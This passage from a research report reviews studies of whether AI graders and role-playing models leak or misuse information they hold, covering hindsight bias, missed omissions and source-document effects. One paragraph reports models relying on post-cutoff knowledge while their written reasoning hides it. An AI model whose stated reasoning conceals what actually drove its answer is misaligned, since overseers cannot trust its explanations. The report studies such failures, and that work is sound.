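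Net use also depended on the question. It was 82 points when the companion asked what the speakers had said, but 50 when the companion asked what to do next. Some of the leak therefore seems to come from a question that invites the hidden content.

Zhang also told the models to write the character's line as the author of the scene, and they leaked nearly as much as in role-play. Zhang suggests this is because fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes things the characters don't notice. A model trained on fiction would have learned to continue a scene using all the information in it.

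### Strong models mostly keep the boundary

Five of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in every main condition, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. These models still passed on about 99% of what their characters were allowed to know, so they weren't just refusing to talk. The sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points with the language list and 36 when the record stated that the character hadn't understood. More reasoning effort lowered the 26 to 3.

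Size alone doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked 71 and 78 points in the two main conditions. Among the small Qwen3.5 models, net use with the language list rose from 14 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 83 in the 9-billion-parameter one.

But models that did well in one format didn't always do well in another. Zhang's second set of scenes used a sparser prompt, and two of the open-weight models that had leaked heavily in the first set now leaked very little. To find out why, Zhang added features of the first prompt to the second that don't affect whether the character can hear: the opening instructions, the description of the character, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question.

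| Model | Sparse prompt | One feature restored | All four restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 62 (layout of the record) | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9 | 68 (character description) | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.5 | 15 (character description) | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 (layout or character description) | 21 |

The numbers are net use of unheard speech, in percentage points. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point even with all four features restored.

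Withholding the secret from the models worked better than asking them to disregard it, as it had in the experiments on people. Zhang replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the open-weight models, this cut net use from 61 points to zero and left the use of permitted information almost unchanged. Having the models filter the information themselves worked less well. When they had to list what the character could perceive and answer from that list, leaks fell by 65% on average, but some models included the secret in the list. When the secret was speech the character couldn't understand, GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of its lists.

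### Does it help to tell the model who doesn't know?

Stating what a character doesn't know can help a model answer questions about that character. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) used false-belief stories similar to the violin puzzle. In a first test, they added a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" to each event the character had missed. Models then answered many more false-belief questions correctly, and did no worse when the character's belief was true.

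Jeon and Lee turned this into a prompting method in which the model first writes down what the character does and doesn't know, then reasons to an answer. It scored 7.3% higher on average than existing prompts on false-belief questions. On one set of stories, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 41% with a plain prompt to 86% with this method, and GPT-4o's rose from 89% to 97%. Both models are old, and the newer one had much less room to improve.

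The same kind of help was less effective in role-play. Zhang found that a sentence saying the character doesn't speak the language lowered net use by 33 points, but six of the 11 models still leaked between 39 and 69 points. Models seem to apply a stated limit more reliably when they answer a question about a character than when they play one.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows can even backfire. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked for yes-or-no verdicts, which makes their experiment the closest of these to grading. They adapted 65 scenarios from an earlier dataset. In each scenario, someone must make a decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. The model saw each scenario with and without the person's race and gender, so the experimenters knew what it would have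 said without that information.

The table below gives the average distance between the informed answer and the blind one, in log-odds. Zero means the two answers were the same. A shift of 1.34 would move a model from a 50% chance of saying yes to 79%.

| What the experimenters told the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
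| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only this redacted version (after showing the full one) | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the verdicts further from the blind ones, though most of them made the models favour particular groups less. The instruction to answer as if the model didn't know was the worst, and it also made the models much more likely to say yes, especially where they would have said no blind. If a grader reacted the same way, telling it to pretend it hadn't seen the source could make it more lenient for reasons that have nothing to do with the source. (Log-odds can exaggerate the practical effect, since a model that is nearly certain can move a long way on this scale without changing its answer.)

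Models can also overcorrect. Christian and Mazor had models take sides in disputes between a user and someone else. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average, but when told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party. They had more success showing the model the answer of a fresh copy of itself that had seen only the redacted scenario. Both models usually adopted that answer, and their judgements moved closer to the blind verdicts.

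Models also have trouble setting aside knowledge from training, and their written reasoning may not reveal that they used it. When Li and colleagues told models to forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes, reasoning models still benefited more from knowing them than other models did. Yet 98.8% of the reasoning they wrote did not refer to anything after the cutoff date. One comparison suggests that the advantage came from knowledge rather than easier questions. On questions about late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data did not. The two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. A grader could likewise rely on a source without mentioning it in its explanation.

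### Hindsight bias in models

*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured resistance to hindsight bias with a questionnaire designed for people. Five models (o1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-32B) got the top score of 1.00, while people averaged 0.80. But the questionnaire didn't compare a model's answers with and without knowledge of an outcome, so it can't show whether knowing the outcome changes the model's judgment. The models may also have seen the questionnaire in training. Zhou and colleagues reworded three of their other tests to check for this and found little change, but they didn't reword the hindsight test.

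A better test compares a model's estimates of some quantity with and without access to the true value. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes one modelled on the human experiments, in which the model estimates what independent evaluators who don't know the true value would say. If its estimates are closer to the true value when it has been shown that value, the model has hindsight bias.

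Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested recent models on 90 short everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. Each model first rated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, Jhang told it that one of the outcomes had happened and asked it to set this aside and say what it would have predicted from the situation alone. Fischhoff's students, given nearly the same instruction, raised the reported outcome's rating by 9.2 points on average. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all lowered it slightly, with Gemini 3.8 Flash lowering it by about 2 points at low reasoning effort and 4 at high effort.

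The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang doesn't identify a cause. The situations also come from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training. Unlike Fischhoff's students, Claude Sonnet 5.5 clearly responded to the instruction, since its estimates rose by 3.9 points when Jhang left it out. If graders behave like the models in this test, telling them to discount the source could make them slightly too strict.

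In medicine, the case description given to a model can already contain hindsight. Some tests of diagnostic skill use one model to simulate a patient's examination results while another tries to work out the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that telling the simulator the final diagnosis had little or no effect, but that diagnosis was much easier when the case description was based on records written at discharge than when it reconstructed what doctors knew when the patient arrived.

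Knowing the whole case also helps in deciding what to look for. In *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), the first three pieces of evidence raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by 30 points when they were chosen using the whole case, and by 7.5 points when they weren't. This fits Fischhoff's suggestion that people who know a result know where to look for reasons.

### Judging what others can solve or see

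Two further studies attribute models' mistakes about less capable people or agents to the curse of knowledge, but neither isolates that cause. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) examined 21 models that estimated how hard exam questions are for students. In one subject area, about a third of the questions that students found hardest were solved by more than 90% of the models. The paper argues that models can't "unsee" the correct answers and so can't imagine a struggling student's misconceptions. Yet the models' estimates matched the students' difficulties better than the models' own mistakes did, so the models weren't simply assuming that whatever was easy for them was easy for everyone. The study also didn't include a comparison with models that didn't know the answers.

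In the other experiment, reported in *Emergence*, Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025) had a "leader" guide a "follower" through simulated rooms to find an object such as an apple. The leader had a map of everything, while the follower could see only two metres ahead. The leader located the target in 35% of episodes, but the team reached it in only 17%. Baek and colleagues attribute the difference to the curse of knowledge. In one failure, the leader told the follower to move forward when the follower was facing a wall.

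However, a single agent with full vision reached the target in only 16% of episodes, so poor navigation may account for much of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash also played both leader and follower in one shared context, so the follower only pretended not to know what the leader knew. Followers asked twice as many questions in successful episodes as in failed ones, as we would expect if questions expose missing information, but this doesn't show that the questions caused the success.

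### From characters to graders

A grader judges a text rather than speaking as the reader, which in some ways is closer to the out-of-character question that most of Zhang's models answered correctly. This is one reason to expect a smaller effect in grading than in role-play. Another is that the companion's question pushes a model to produce the secret, and a grader isn't asked that question.

But Zhang's out-of-character question was easy, because the scene record often stated outright whether the character could hear. A grading prompt doesn't label the 12% and 18% as missing from the hospital summary, so the grader has to keep track of which document each fact came from and then decide whether what remains is enough for a reader. If it gets this wrong, its verdict may not show the mistake, whereas a character who mentions the mirror reveals the leak.

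GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 set aside what was in their context almost perfectly, which rules out the broadest version of the hypothesis, that language models cannot do this. A strong model might still fail to do it in some grading prompts. Zhang's prompts for the proprietary models included some statement of what the character could hear or understand, while a grading prompt can include a source document without saying that the reader won't have it. Because format also affects the results, a grader could show no leniency gap with one template and a clear gap with another, so a test with a single template wouldn't be conclusive.

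Even if a gap appeared, graders might not make the mistake for the same reasons people do. Gemma-4-31B went from never leaking to leaking most of the time when only the layout changed, so it was able to avoid leaking. It seems to apply a rule in some formats and not in others, unlike Fischhoff's students, who couldn't recover their uninformed view even when they tried. If habits learned from fiction cause the role-play leaks, those habits may not affect grading at all. The evidence on reasoning effort doesn't settle the cause either. More reasoning nearly eliminated the leak in Claude Sonnet 5.5, as the theory of insufficient correction would predict, but for speech in an unknown language it made no difference on average across seven open-weight models.

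A grader might also pass the hospital sentence because it has taken "is this claim justified?" to mean "does the annual report support this claim?" It would then give the same verdict as a grader that is mistaken about what the reader can see, without making that mistake itself. A follow-up question could help distinguish the two cases, much as Zhang checked whether models had understood the scene. In a separate call with the same documents, the experimenter could ask what evidence the summary itself gives for the claim. If the grader lists the trial figures, it has confused the summary with the report. If it answers that there is none but still passes the sentence, it has correctly identified what the summary contains, and a clearer instruction may be enough to fix the verdict.

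## Do AI graders notice a missing step or premise?

Graders often pass texts that leave out something important. In one experiment, four graders passed between 78% and 99% of maths solutions that lacked a required step. The rate depends a lot on the question the grader has to answer, and graders do much better when they have a list of what should be there. A reasonable reader would also forgive some of the gaps. No experimenter tested graders on texts with known omissions both with and without the writer's context, so the results show how often graders miss omissions but not whether shared context makes them miss more.

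### A proof that leaves out its rule

The clearest example comes from a set of logic puzzles. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, gave models a list of numbered facts and rules and asked them to prove a conclusion in as many ways as they could. A set S of the puzzle's premises counts as a way of proving the conclusion G if

S ⊢ G, and S′ ⊬ G for every smaller set S′ contained in S

where ⊢ means "logically entails". The set must be enough to prove the conclusion and must have nothing to spare. A derivation that leaves out a premise it needs fails the first condition.

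Under Rule 5 of one puzzle, if Operational and Dispensers are both true, then Controlled is true (each word stands for a full sentence). One model derived Controlled from Operational, Dispensers and Rule 5. Another model, QwQ-32B, derived it from Operational and Dispensers alone, which don't entail it. Wu and colleagues had a language model translate each step into formal notation, then ran Prover9, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Prover9 accepted only the first derivation, while the language-model graders accepted both. Wu and colleagues call this a gap-filling bias, and suggest that the graders filled in the missing rule from the puzzle or from their own judgment of what was plausible.

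Graders could also be too strict. In another derivation for the same puzzle, a model cited every premise it needed but combined several logical moves in one step. Prover9 confirmed that the step was valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a grader, marked it invalid.

Three language-model graders agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps and 71% to 84% of whole proofs, even though they had reference proofs to compare with. The method that used Prover9 agreed on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs without reference proofs. These figures cover errors of every kind, and Wu and colleagues don't say how many of the disagreements came from gap-filling.

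Anyone reading QwQ-32B's derivation could also find Rule 5 in the puzzle, so a person checking it might well have supplied the rule too. The reader of the hospital summary in the earlier example, by contrast, has no access to the trial figures. Leaving out Rule 5 still counts as an error, because the task was to list all the premises.

### Solutions with a step deleted

In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) tested how often graders miss a deliberate gap in worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. Madiraju left some solutions intact, deleted a required computational step from some, and added an invented but plausible supporting fact to others. Four graders then said whether the answer followed. The table gives the percentage of solutions each grader flagged as invalid. The last column adds the balanced accuracy for deleted steps, calculated from those percentages.

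| Grader | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented | Balanced accuracy, deleted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 0.51 |

Every grader passed most of the solutions with a deleted step, and two of the four did barely better than chance. Qwen2.5-3B answered "VALID" to 148 of 150 items, so its result is weak evidence about omissions in particular. Gemma-4-26B's result is more informative because it did flag about 44 of 150 solutions with an invented fact. It flagged only 7 of 150 with a deleted step and 3 of 150 intact ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

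Madiraju had predicted the opposite, that graders would be more lenient about invented support than about gaps. The smallest grader noticed the most deleted steps, so size didn't help here. However, Gemma-4-26B ran in a compressed form that may have weakened it. All four graders are small by current standards, and stronger ones might do better.

The graders may also have been right to pass many of these solutions. In an invented example, a shop receives 6 crates of 8 bottles and breaks 5, and the problem asks how many bottles are left. A full solution says that 6 × 8 = 48 and 48 − 5 = 43. If the first equation is removed, the answer still follows from the problem, and most readers can see where the 48 came from. Madiraju also points out that the graders were asked whether the answer follows, not whether the solution shows every step, so passing a solution is defensible if the missing step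 can be worked out from the rest. The results show that graders are insensitive to missing steps under this instruction, but not that they accept bad reasoning.

Madiraju didn't try telling the graders to check that every step was present. The test also didn't include solutions with plain arithmetic errors, which would have shown whether the smaller graders miss omissions in particular or miss nearly all errors.

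### Definitions with a phrase deleted

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. A program deleted a qualifying phrase from 2,678 of them and replaced key words in the rest with related but wrong ones. Models then saw one definition at a time and said whether it was correct, a question that makes omissions harder to excuse. They didn't see the standard, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

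One definition describes standby redundancy as the use of spare elements "left inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element". The false version ends at "occurs". GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, explained that the spare starts when the primary element fails, then called the shortened definition correct. It supplied the missing phrase without noting that the definition lacked it. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with demand paging, a technique for moving data from auxiliary storage to main storage. The false version omitted the destination, but Opus 4.6 described the data as moving into main memory and accepted the definition.

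This is close to what the curse of knowledge predicts. People look up a definition because they don't know the term, but the models judged these definitions the way someone who already knew the term would. That knowledge came from the models' training rather than the prompt, so a leniency gap wouldn't reveal this kind of mistake.

The overall results in the next table look quite different from the two examples. The first three columns are percentages, and the balanced accuracy is again calculated from them.

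| Model | Correct definitions accepted | Deletions caught | Word swaps caught | Balanced accuracy, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6 | 48.4 | 83.2 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2 | 93.9 | 99.0 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3 | 94.4 | 98.7 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 37.8 | 91.6 | 98.3 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no reasoning | 22.2 | 89.6 | 95.5 | 0.56 |
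| GPT-5 Nano, no reasoning | 32.9 | 87.2 | 96.0 | 0.60 |

Five of the six models caught around 90% of the deletions, but they also rejected most of the correct definitions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 84% of the correct ones. Opus 4.6 caught far fewer deletions, but its balanced accuracy is about as good as the others' because it also rejected fewer correct definitions. Every model caught word swaps more often than deletions. Of the 69 false definitions that all six models accepted, 62 were missing a phrase.

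Ejaz and colleagues also read samples of the explanations. In 62% of the sampled cases where Opus 4.6 wrongly accepted a definition, its explanation identified the problem but treated it as unimportant. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figure was 22%. So a grader can pass an incomplete text either because it misses the gap or because it detects the gap and excuses it. A stricter instruction might fix the second problem but probably not the first.

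Ejaz and colleagues suggest that reasoning can make a model worse at noticing gaps by giving it the chance to fill them in. They found 78 false definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other models rejected. But they searched specifically for such cases, and on average GPT-5.2 caught almost exactly as many deletions with reasoning as without.

Some deletions may not have made the definitions wrong. One definition says a system is conversational if "the interaction between the user and the system resembles a human dialog", and the version counted as false drops "between the user and the system". Ejaz and colleagues consider the phrase crucial because without it the interaction could be between two systems, but they admit that people would struggle to notice its absence.

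### Why an absence is harder to find than a false statement

A grader can check a false statement against what it knows, but to notice a missing one, it must first work out what the complete text would contain and then check each part of that against the page. Madiraju gives a version of this explanation, as do Ejaz and colleagues. If the grader has only a vague idea of the complete solution, nothing in the text will prompt it to look for the missing part.

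AI graders may also overlook missing steps partly because of how language models read. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asked which ones were missing. The scores combine the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.5%, GPT-4.1-mini 30.2% and Llama 4 Maverick 32.8%. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, all three scored about 99.5%.

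These models were given the complete text, so they didn't have to imagine it. Fu and colleagues propose that the problem comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each part of a text to other parts. Attention matches against "keys" that belong to words in the text, and a gap has no words, so it has no key. When the researchers put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which fits this idea. But the models date from early 2025, and the best of them already scored above 95% on sequences of numbers, so models don't always miss gaps.

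Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a more practical version with medical notes. AI tools now draft these notes from recordings of consultations, and a grader can compare the draft with the transcript. The researchers made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and measured how often a grader scored the flawed note below the other, where guessing would give 0.5. Across eight grader designs, the result was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Rewording the instructions or taking a vote changed how often graders flagged errors, but didn't make them good enough at telling the notes apart to be useful.

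This report's hypothesis concerns a slightly different kind of omission, in which a text like the hospital summary keeps a claim but leaves out the evidence for it. A note that fails to record an allergy is missing a fact instead. The result still matters for the idea that a source document might make graders stricter by exposing what a text has left out, because Fox and colleagues' graders had the full transcript and mostly failed to notice the omissions. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught objective errors.

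Graders did better at finding omissions when the researchers had them first list the facts that the transcript established and then look for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete ones, and another caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, but the improvement supports the view that graders need something definite to look for.

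Graders can catch nearly all omissions when someone else supplies a list of what must be present. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) studied argument graphs, which are diagrams of an argument's claims and how they support or attack each other. A schema lists the fields each part of the graph must have. When they removed a required field, Gemini 3.7 Flash detected the omission in all three attempts for 93% of the graphs, and in at least one attempt for 96%. It also wrongly flagged 9.8% of correct graphs, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.92. That is far better than any grader did with deleted steps or phrases.

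Missing fields are easy to detect because the schema names each one, and an ordinary program found them all in about a millisecond. But Bąba and Chudziak's schema didn't list the permitted types of argument, and a model that generated graphs under it entered invalid types in 24 of 112 graphs. Neither the program nor the language-model reviewer had a criterion for objecting to them. Most ordinary prose also lacks a specification, since nobody writes down in advance which pieces of evidence a summary must contain.

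### When is an omission a fault?

All writing leaves something out. A proof that justified every addition would be unreadable, and a summary that included all its evidence would be as long as the report it summarised. A grader that flagged every unstated step would be useless. When judging whether a text justifies its claims, a grader can reasonably count an omission as a fault if the intended reader couldn't, with reasonable effort, restore the missing piece from the text and what they already have.

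Under this standard, omitting 6 × 8 = 48 is harmless to anyone who has read the problem. Leaving out "in a primary element" is harmless to an engineer but may not be to a student. But no reader, however skilled, could work out the hospital's figures of 12% and 18% from the sentence "The discharge programme cut readmissions". A cardiologist may find the claim more plausible than a patient does, but neither can reconstruct the trial from the summary.

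*Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an expert may prefer a compressed proof because they can supply the missing steps, while a novice needs those steps written out. Even an expert may want every detail when confirming a new result. So an instruction to check for "missing steps" is incomplete unless it specifies who the reader is.

How much a proof can leave out depends on its purpose as well as its readers. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) wrote guidelines for 13 people who graded more than 5,000 proofs by language models. The graders could forgive a skipped step that followed without much work, or a missing special case that was easy to settle. They had to fail a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious, generalised from a pattern without proving it, or left out heavy algebra,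 even if it explained how the algebra would go.

The grading standard was this strict because the proofs were partly a test of the models. The models had been told not to skip steps, so the graders were to assume that a model that called a step trivial didn't know how to derive it. The same gap might be acceptable in a textbook, because the author isn't being tested. A grader that fills in the missing algebra gives the model credit for work the model didn't do.

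Language models can grade proofs quite well when given an explicit standard. GPT-5's verdicts matched human verdicts on 89.3% of a test set, while pairs of human graders agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had marked. But those verdicts cover all kinds of error, so a grader could reach that level and still be poor at noticing omissions.

Petrov and colleagues come closer to testing omissions alone. After a separate check of the final answer, they used GPT-OSS-120B to check that each step of a solution followed from the problem, an earlier step or a standard mathematical fact. They compared the results with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 200 solutions and settled the 17 disagreements by hand. The checks were wrong in 13 of these, and in 10 of the 13, GPT-OSS-120B had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Most of those 10 solutions used an approach that could plausibly have worked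 if completed. There may have been more such mistakes, because the researchers didn't look for omissions that both models had missed.

Missing steps were the most common reason for error, but errors were rare. The same check rejected many incomplete proofs. When Petrov and colleagues pressed models to be very brief, the share of solutions that passed fell by 10.9 percentage points for the median model and by 31.7 for GPT-5.6 Sol. They explain that the models had skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. Rewarding brevity may therefore lead to more omissions, and a grader with clear instructions will catch at least some of them.

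Evidence from harder mathematics is mixed. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports that human graders of university-level proofs follow the reasoning and penalise breaks in it, while language models give credit for almost anything coherent. In *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, human experts and a language-model grader both named incomplete reasoning as the main failing in proofs of one theorem. On another topic, the grader named it again, but the experts mostly saw a different kind of error. Graders can evidently recognise an incomplete argument, though they don't always do so when people would.

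### How much room is there for a leniency gap?

These miss rates make it harder to test whether shared context makes graders more lenient. Gemma-4-26B passed 95.3% of texts with omissions, so if that is its baseline, showing it more context could raise its pass rate by at most 4.7 points. An experimenter who found that context didn't make such a grader more lenient might conclude that context does no harm, when the grader was already missing nearly all the omissions.

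The models that judged software definitions leave more room for the pass rate on shortened definitions to rise. GPT-5.2 with reasoning caught 93.9% of deletions, but it also rejected two thirds of the correct definitions. If it were given the standard, it would probably accept more of the correct ones, and it might also accept more of the shortened ones because it had become more lenient overall rather than worse at noticing gaps.

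Another of Madiraju's experiments suggests how context might have an effect. Models answered maths problems instead of grading solutions, and each question included a premise that the problem didn't support. One question was about a total in dollars. When the premise was that a character was born in Ohio, a model replied that the problem gave no financial information. When the premise was instead that the character sold each item for $3, the model multiplied and answered $42. The four models tested pointed out missing information 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the premise supplied a usable number.

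It is reasonable to accept a price that the questioner states, so the models weren't necessarily making a mistake. But the experiment shows that a model may stop mentioning a gap once it has something to fill it with, even if the original problem is still just as incomplete. A source document would also give a grader material to fill gaps. For the hospital summary, the grader would have the 12% and 18% figures from the source, and might no longer point out that the summary omits them.

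## Do graders pass more unsupported claims when they see the source documents?

Graders mostly pass fewer unsupported claims when they see the source documents. In a test with 1,100 claims, showing a grader the sources cut the share of unsupported claims it passed from about 42% to 26%, and it flagged fewer supported ones. But a grader that saw the original articles missed slightly more errors in news summaries, and an incomplete record of which documents were out of date made four graders miss errors they had caught without it. These experiments measure whether claims are true or grounded in the sources, so they can't show whether a grader overlooks evidence that is in the source but not in the text.

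### The same grader with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had a grader judge the same outputs with and without the material the outputs were supposed to follow. The seven public datasets covered question answering, summaries, translation, arithmetic and instruction following. Human labels, answer keys or checking programs that came with the datasets determined what counted as an error. The main grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each item three times in each condition, and the researchers pooled the results.

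The cleanest results come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues took 100 claims from each of its eleven parts. Without the documents, three graders had balanced accuracies between 0.565 and 0.587, a little better than guessing. With the documents, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. A more capable grader didn't make up for a missing document. Without the documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 0.012 higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it costs 10 to 17 times as much.

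For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the study also reports the false alarm rate, which fell from 43% to 15%. The other figures in this table can be calculated from that rate and the balanced accuracy.

| Claims | Passed without the document | Passed with it | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the document | 57% | 85% | +28 |
| Not supported by the document | 42% | 26% | −16 |

For unsupported claims rather than omissions, the leniency gap is −16 points, so the grader was less lenient when it saw the document. Seeing the document also made it much better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, with d′ rising from about 0.4 to 1.7. We would expect this, because a grader that sees only the claim has to guess from how plausible it sounds.

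The source document helped in all eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact, but it helped much less on some other tasks. On HaluEval, a dataset of correct and deliberately false outputs, seeing the source raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.852 for answers to questions. Accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 for dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents, and both of these smaller gains could be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader couldn't make use of such long documents. Asking it to restate the source before judging made its verdicts on the summaries worse, even though most of the restatements were accurate.

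### Does the complaint identify the error?

Scoring is harder when a grader writes its complaints in free text, because each complaint has to be matched to a known error. In RAGTruth, a dataset of answers written from retrieved passages, human annotators marked the exact words that were wrong. Kumar and colleagues used two methods to decide whether a complaint referred to one of these marked errors. The strict method checked whether the complaint quoted words that overlapped with the marked ones, and the generous method asked a small language model whether the complaint identified the error.

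Whether the source passages helped the grader find errors depends on the method. Under the generous method, the grader found 65% of 562 errors without the passages and 91% with them. Under the strict method, it found 95% without them and 92% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The grader scores so high without the passages under the strict method because it quoted so much of each answer. If it flags nearly every sentence, its quotations will overlap with nearly every error, whether or not it has correctly identified what is wrong. In a related test on answers that contained no errors, graders flagged 73% to 80% of the text without the passages and 25% to 57% with them.

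RAGTruth's own scoring method avoids the problem by also penalising graders for flagging text that isn't wrong. All three graders scored higher on this measure when they had the passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.336 with the passages, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.217 without them. So the passages clearly made the graders' complaints more accurate, but the number of extra errors they helped graders find depends on the matching method.

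### More errors missed in news summaries

In news summaries, seeing the source article made the grader miss more errors. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 632 sentences, about half of which contained a factual error. Without the article, the grader flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged only 31% of the correct sentences, but it also found fewer errors. Among sentences scored in both conditions, the share of errors it found fell by a statistically significant 8.4 percentage points.

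This is more likely to have happened because the grader became more selective about what it flagged than because it became lenient in the way the hypothesis predicts. A grader that flags four out of five correct sentences will also flag most errors, even if it can't tell the two apart. Once it has the article, it has grounds to pass most sentences, and it then passes some errors that it used to flag along with the correct ones.

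The signal detection measures support this explanation. The criterion c rose from about −1.16 to −0.25, so the grader needed stronger evidence before it flagged an error. But d′ also rose, from about 0.63 to 1.52, so the grader got better at telling false sentences from correct ones. If only its threshold had moved, it would have caught about 55% of the errors at a 31% false alarm rate, but it caught 84%. A grader that confused its own knowledge with what the text provides should instead get worse at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

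The curse of knowledge also doesn't explain these errors well, because the article doesn't support these sentences, so the grader had no support to fill in from it. A related problem may still have caused some of the missed errors, since a grader could mistake a passage that loosely resembles a false sentence for support. We can't tell from the published totals how often this happened.

### Wrong documents and reference summaries

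A grader might also pass more unsupported claims simply because it has a document, whatever the document contains. Kumar and colleagues tested this on RAGTruth by replacing the passages with those from another item of the same task and similar length. False alarms rose from 12.4 per error-free answer with no passages to 20.9 with the wrong ones, compared with 7.5 with the right ones. The share of errors found also rose, from 61% to 76%, but probably because the grader flagged more text overall. It seems to have looked for support in the wrong passages and flagged text when it found none.

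Irrelevant material doesn't always have this effect. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), it made almost no difference to most graders judging whether requests and responses were safe. Relevant background helped those graders on one dataset but had no significant effect on another. A safety grader can ignore an unrelated passage, but a grader checking an answer against its source can't, because it has nothing else to compare the answer with.

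A correct summary of the right article caused a different problem. Many developers already have a human-written reference summary for each article, and it might seem a convenient thing to give a grader. The next table shows what happened when Gemini 2.5 Flash had the article, the reference summary or both. (The figure for errors flagged with only the reference is calculated from the other two in its row.)

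| What the grader saw besides the summary | Errors flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary didn't help on its own, and adding it to the article undid most of the article's benefit. Two good summaries of the same article will often include different facts, but the grader apparently treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported, even when they were in the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the grader compared the two summaries instead of searching the long article because that was easier, but they didn't test this explanation.

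Research on machine translation has found a similar problem. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) tested scoring programs that take the original sentence, a reference translation and the translation under review as input. They kept a good translation fixed and replaced either the original or the reference with an unrelated sentence. For COMET, a widely used program, replacing the reference lowered the score about ten times as much as replacing the original, even though the translation still matched the original. For two other programs, replacing the reference had 1.3 to 1.5 times the effect of replacing the original. COMET is a specialised scoring model rather than a general language model, but the result shows that a grader can have the source and still make little use of it.

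Reference answers are more useful when a question has only one right answer. On HaluEval's questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 when given the reference answer and 0.852 when given the source material. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference.

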